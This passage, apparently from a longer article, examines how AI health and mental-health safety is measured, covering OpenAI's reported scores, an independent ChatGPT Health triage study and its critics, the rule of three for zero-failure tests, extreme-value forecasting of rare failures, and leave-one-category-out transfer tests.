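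The judges also differed. The automated test measures compliance with OpenAI's taxonomies, which OpenAI also used to teach the model. A high score shows that the model learned the taxonomy, but a clinician can object to something the taxonomy omits. Even two automated tests of the same models can give different results. On suicide and self-harm, the main announcement reports a rise from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's system card addendum splits the topic in two and reports a rise from 87% to 93% on suicidal intent and from 81% to 89% on requests for instructions.

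The clinicians' figures are also hard to interpret on their own, because OpenAI gives the reductions without the underlying rates or margins of error. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 30.5% or from 5% to about 3%. If the 677 responses were split evenly between the two models and 40% of GPT-4o's were undesired, for example, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 51%, before allowing for disagreement among the clinicians.

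### Why difficult cases don't give a failure rate

These scores don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations. A score like this depends on how hard the developer made the test.

Choosing cases this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail on 500 of 10,000 prompts, and 250 of those prompts are the same for both. If the developer builds a test from the first model's 500 failures, the first model fails all of them and the second fails only half. The second model looks better, although both fail equally often on the full set of prompts.

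This effect may explain some of the rise from 27% to 92%, because OpenAI built that test around its earlier models' failures, but it is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing difficult cases without looking at any model's response, or by drawing them equally from the failures of every model in the comparison.

OpenAI also estimated the change in live use. Compared with the August version, responses that fell short of its taxonomies became about 65% less common in conversations about mental health and suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. These estimates are closer to what users experienced, but they depend on how well OpenAI finds the relevant conversations.

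### The test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) got a far more alarming result when they independently tested another OpenAI product, ChatGPT Health, within days of its launch in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

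Clinicians described each of 30 medical scenarios twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians assigned the correct level of urgency. The team then varied the patient's race and sex, whether anyone had offered false reassurance or alarm, and whether the patient had difficulty getting care. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, for a total of 960 responses.

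Only four of the 60 descriptions had "go to the emergency department now" as the single correct answer. They covered two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The team later tested four textbook emergencies separately.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma, with test results | 16 | 13 |
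| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The 52% rate represents 33 of the first 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 concern asthma. Including the textbook emergencies would reduce the rate to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use, because the researchers did not choose the conditions in proportion to how often users have them.

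The 64 responses also provide much less evidence than 64 different patients would. When a test asks about each situation m times, the number of independent cases it is worth is roughly

effective number = responses / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between responses to the same description. The counts in the table imply a ρ of about 0.62, so the 64 responses are worth about six independent cases. Three failures in six cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%.

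In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers wrote that the model was not really being tested 960 times if the variations barely affected its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the small sample made the rate imprecise, but replied that the failures were clear and could harm patients. That is a fair defence of the finding about asthma, but it doesn't make 52% a reliable rate for emergencies in general.

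The study's results on suicidal thoughts may matter more for rare cases. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line, but the banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. A developer that tests only messages with relevant details would miss this kind of failure, so tests of rare cases should include versions with irrelevant ones.

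### Replies to the study

OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company said it had designed the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. The study required the product to choose one of four levels of urgency after a single message.

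Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They gave the same descriptions to six other models, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances, and changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer. These are the results for the four emergency descriptions:

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
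|---|---|---|
| Original | Choice of four levels | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Choice of four levels | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as under-triage was only one level too low. Many told the patient to see someone the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The AI judges scored only the main recommendation, so they counted these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who checked two of them considered both appropriate and safe.

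The format effect doesn't always go in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma description, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to choose a level and in all 25 when it answered freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend multi-turn tests with scripted answers to the model's questions.

Their study did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so it doesn't rule out failures in that product. It also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. But it shows that a developer could halve or double a measured failure rate without changing the model. Experts should therefore judge responses in the form that users receive.

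Weilnhammer and colleagues found a much lower rate for psychiatric emergencies, which the 15 chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%). The published 95% interval is 1.8% to 15.9% because the team accounted for repeated use of the same 28 emergencies. If the 415 responses were independent, the interval would be about 4% to 8%. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 mistakes, so selecting low-confidence responses for expert review would have missed them all.

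### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose experts judge n responses and find no failures. Setting the chance of such a result, (1 − p)^n for a failure rate of p, to 5% gives the highest rate that it leaves plausible:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n, with 95% confidence.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Responses needed, with no failures | Expert hours at ten responses an hour |
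|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 300 | 30 |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 3,000 |

The 170 experts in the earlier illustration, working 5 hours a month each, would need about three and a half months for the last row, with no hours left for other tasks. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule requires independent cases. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies would seem to rule out a failure rate above 2.3%. But they cover only four conditions. If responses to the same condition always agreed, the test would amount to four cases, and a failure rate as high as 53% would remain plausible. (For so few cases the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than 3/n.)

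If experts recognise only three quarters of failures, finding none in n responses bounds the true failure rate at 4/n instead of 3/n. False alarms are a bigger practical problem than missed failures. Experts who wrongly reject 1% of good responses would report about 300 failures in 30,000 responses from a perfect model. On behaviours where clinicians disagree about a quarter of the time, finding no failures in 30,000 responses is almost impossible, however good the model is. The developer would have to define failure narrowly, for instance as a reply that any competent clinician would call dangerous, and have a second expert check every reported failure.

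A test that contains only the rare situation often doesn't need a bound as low as 0.01%. Suppose the situation makes up 0.01% of messages and experts find no failures in 300 randomly chosen cases of it. The failure rate within the situation is then probably below 1%, so fewer than one message in a million should be a failure of this type. Experts would have to judge three million random messages to establish the same bound. Testing only the rare situation works only if the 300 cases represent the whole situation, including cases that a screening classifier would miss.

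### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The rule of three uses only whether each response was a failure. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues gets more information from each query by using p, the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. It can therefore distinguish between two queries that both produced a good response, even though one would fail once in a million attempts and the other once in a hundred.

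The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each test query, either by sampling many responses or from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular response.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the test queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

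The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest scores follow such a line once the sample is large enough. In terms of p, this means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this example, with invented numbers, it shrinks by a quarter:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Probability of the behaviour | Source |
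|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 0.03% | Test |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 0.25% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1.1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3.4% | Forecast |

Even when each query is very unlikely to cause a failure, the risk adds up across many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the riskiest query. They also forecast the share of queries whose probability of failure exceeds a chosen threshold.

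They compared their forecasts with results from larger sets of up to 100,000 generated queries, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of the tests of misuse, and in 72% across all their settings for this task. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make an unsafe model look ready for release.

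For the combined risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. Forecasts with the smaller error are useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention but too imprecise for stating a failure rate.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific response, which is easy to calculate. To find out whether responses are bad in any way, someone has to judge many of them. Judging 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries would take 10,000 expert hours at the earlier pace. Since only the highest scores affect the line, a developer could use an AI judge to find the 20 riskiest queries and have experts judge 100 responses to each, which would take 200 hours. The forecast would be too low if the AI judge missed a whole type of failure.

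The method's central assumption is that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not their kind. Real users may change what they ask when a new model can do more, and people trying to misuse it will adapt to its defences. A small test may also miss a rare kind of query entirely. If only one user in 50,000 hints at suicide in a private code, a test of 1,000 queries will probably include no such hints, and the ten highest scores will come from other kinds of query. Extending the line then predicts only the kinds of risk already in the test, so the developer also needs the earlier estimates of unseen types.

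### Leaving out one category

None of these tests shows whether expert data on one kind of case helps with another. A developer relies on such transfer wherever it has too few comparisons to fill a cell of its taxonomy.

A leave-one-category-out test measures it directly. The developer trains a reward model on all the expert comparisons except those in one category, such as delusions, and tests it on that category. It also trains one version on all the expert comparisons and another on none of them. The share of the benefit that carries over is

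transfer = (accuracy without the category − accuracy without expert data) / (accuracy with all expert data − accuracy without expert data).

With invented accuracies, the results might look like this:

| Category | No expert data | All except this category | All expert data | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 55% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Indirect hints of suicidal intent | 58% | 62% | 78% | 20% |
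| Emotional reliance | 60% | 60% | 72% | 0% |

Here the developer could collect fewer comparisons about delusions and spend the time on the other two categories. It could also be more confident in how the model would handle a new type of delusion than in how it would handle a new way of hinting at suicide.

Leaving out a category also makes the training set smaller, so the developer should remove the same number of randomly chosen comparisons from the full version. If similar conversations are filed under two categories, the developer must remove them all from the training set, or the model will have trained on near-copies of the test cases. With 200 test pairs per category, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. The developer should also repeat the test on the main model, since a better reward model doesn't always produce better replies.

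No developer appears to have published such a test on expert comparisons of rare cases. Before-and-after scores are a weak substitute. OpenAI's system card addendum also covers nine categories unrelated to distress, such as hate and personal data. Between August and October 2025, GPT-5's scores rose in eight of them, by up to 12.5 percentage points, and fell slightly in the ninth, extremism. Training on conversations with distressed users may have made the model more careful in general, but OpenAI may also have changed other things.

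The triage studies give some reason to doubt that training on easy cases helps with hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. ChatGPT Health recognised every textbook emergency but often missed the asthma attack, where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In its explanations, it noted an early sign of respiratory failure and then dismissed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Weilnhammer and colleagues found similar reasoning in psychiatric cases, where chatbots often recognised severe deterioration but did not treat it as an emergency because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent.

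These results show that success on obvious cases doesn't guarantee success on subtle ones. The cause of the gap is unclear because nobody outside the companies knows which cases were in the training data. To find out, a developer could train one reward model on comparisons that experts decided quickly and unanimously, and another on the same number of comparisons, including difficult ones. The developer would then test both models on the same difficult pairs, each judged by several experts with plenty of time. If the models did equally well, the developer could collect mostly easy comparisons, which cost far less. If the second model did better, the difficult comparisons would be worth paying for, even though experts agree on them less often.
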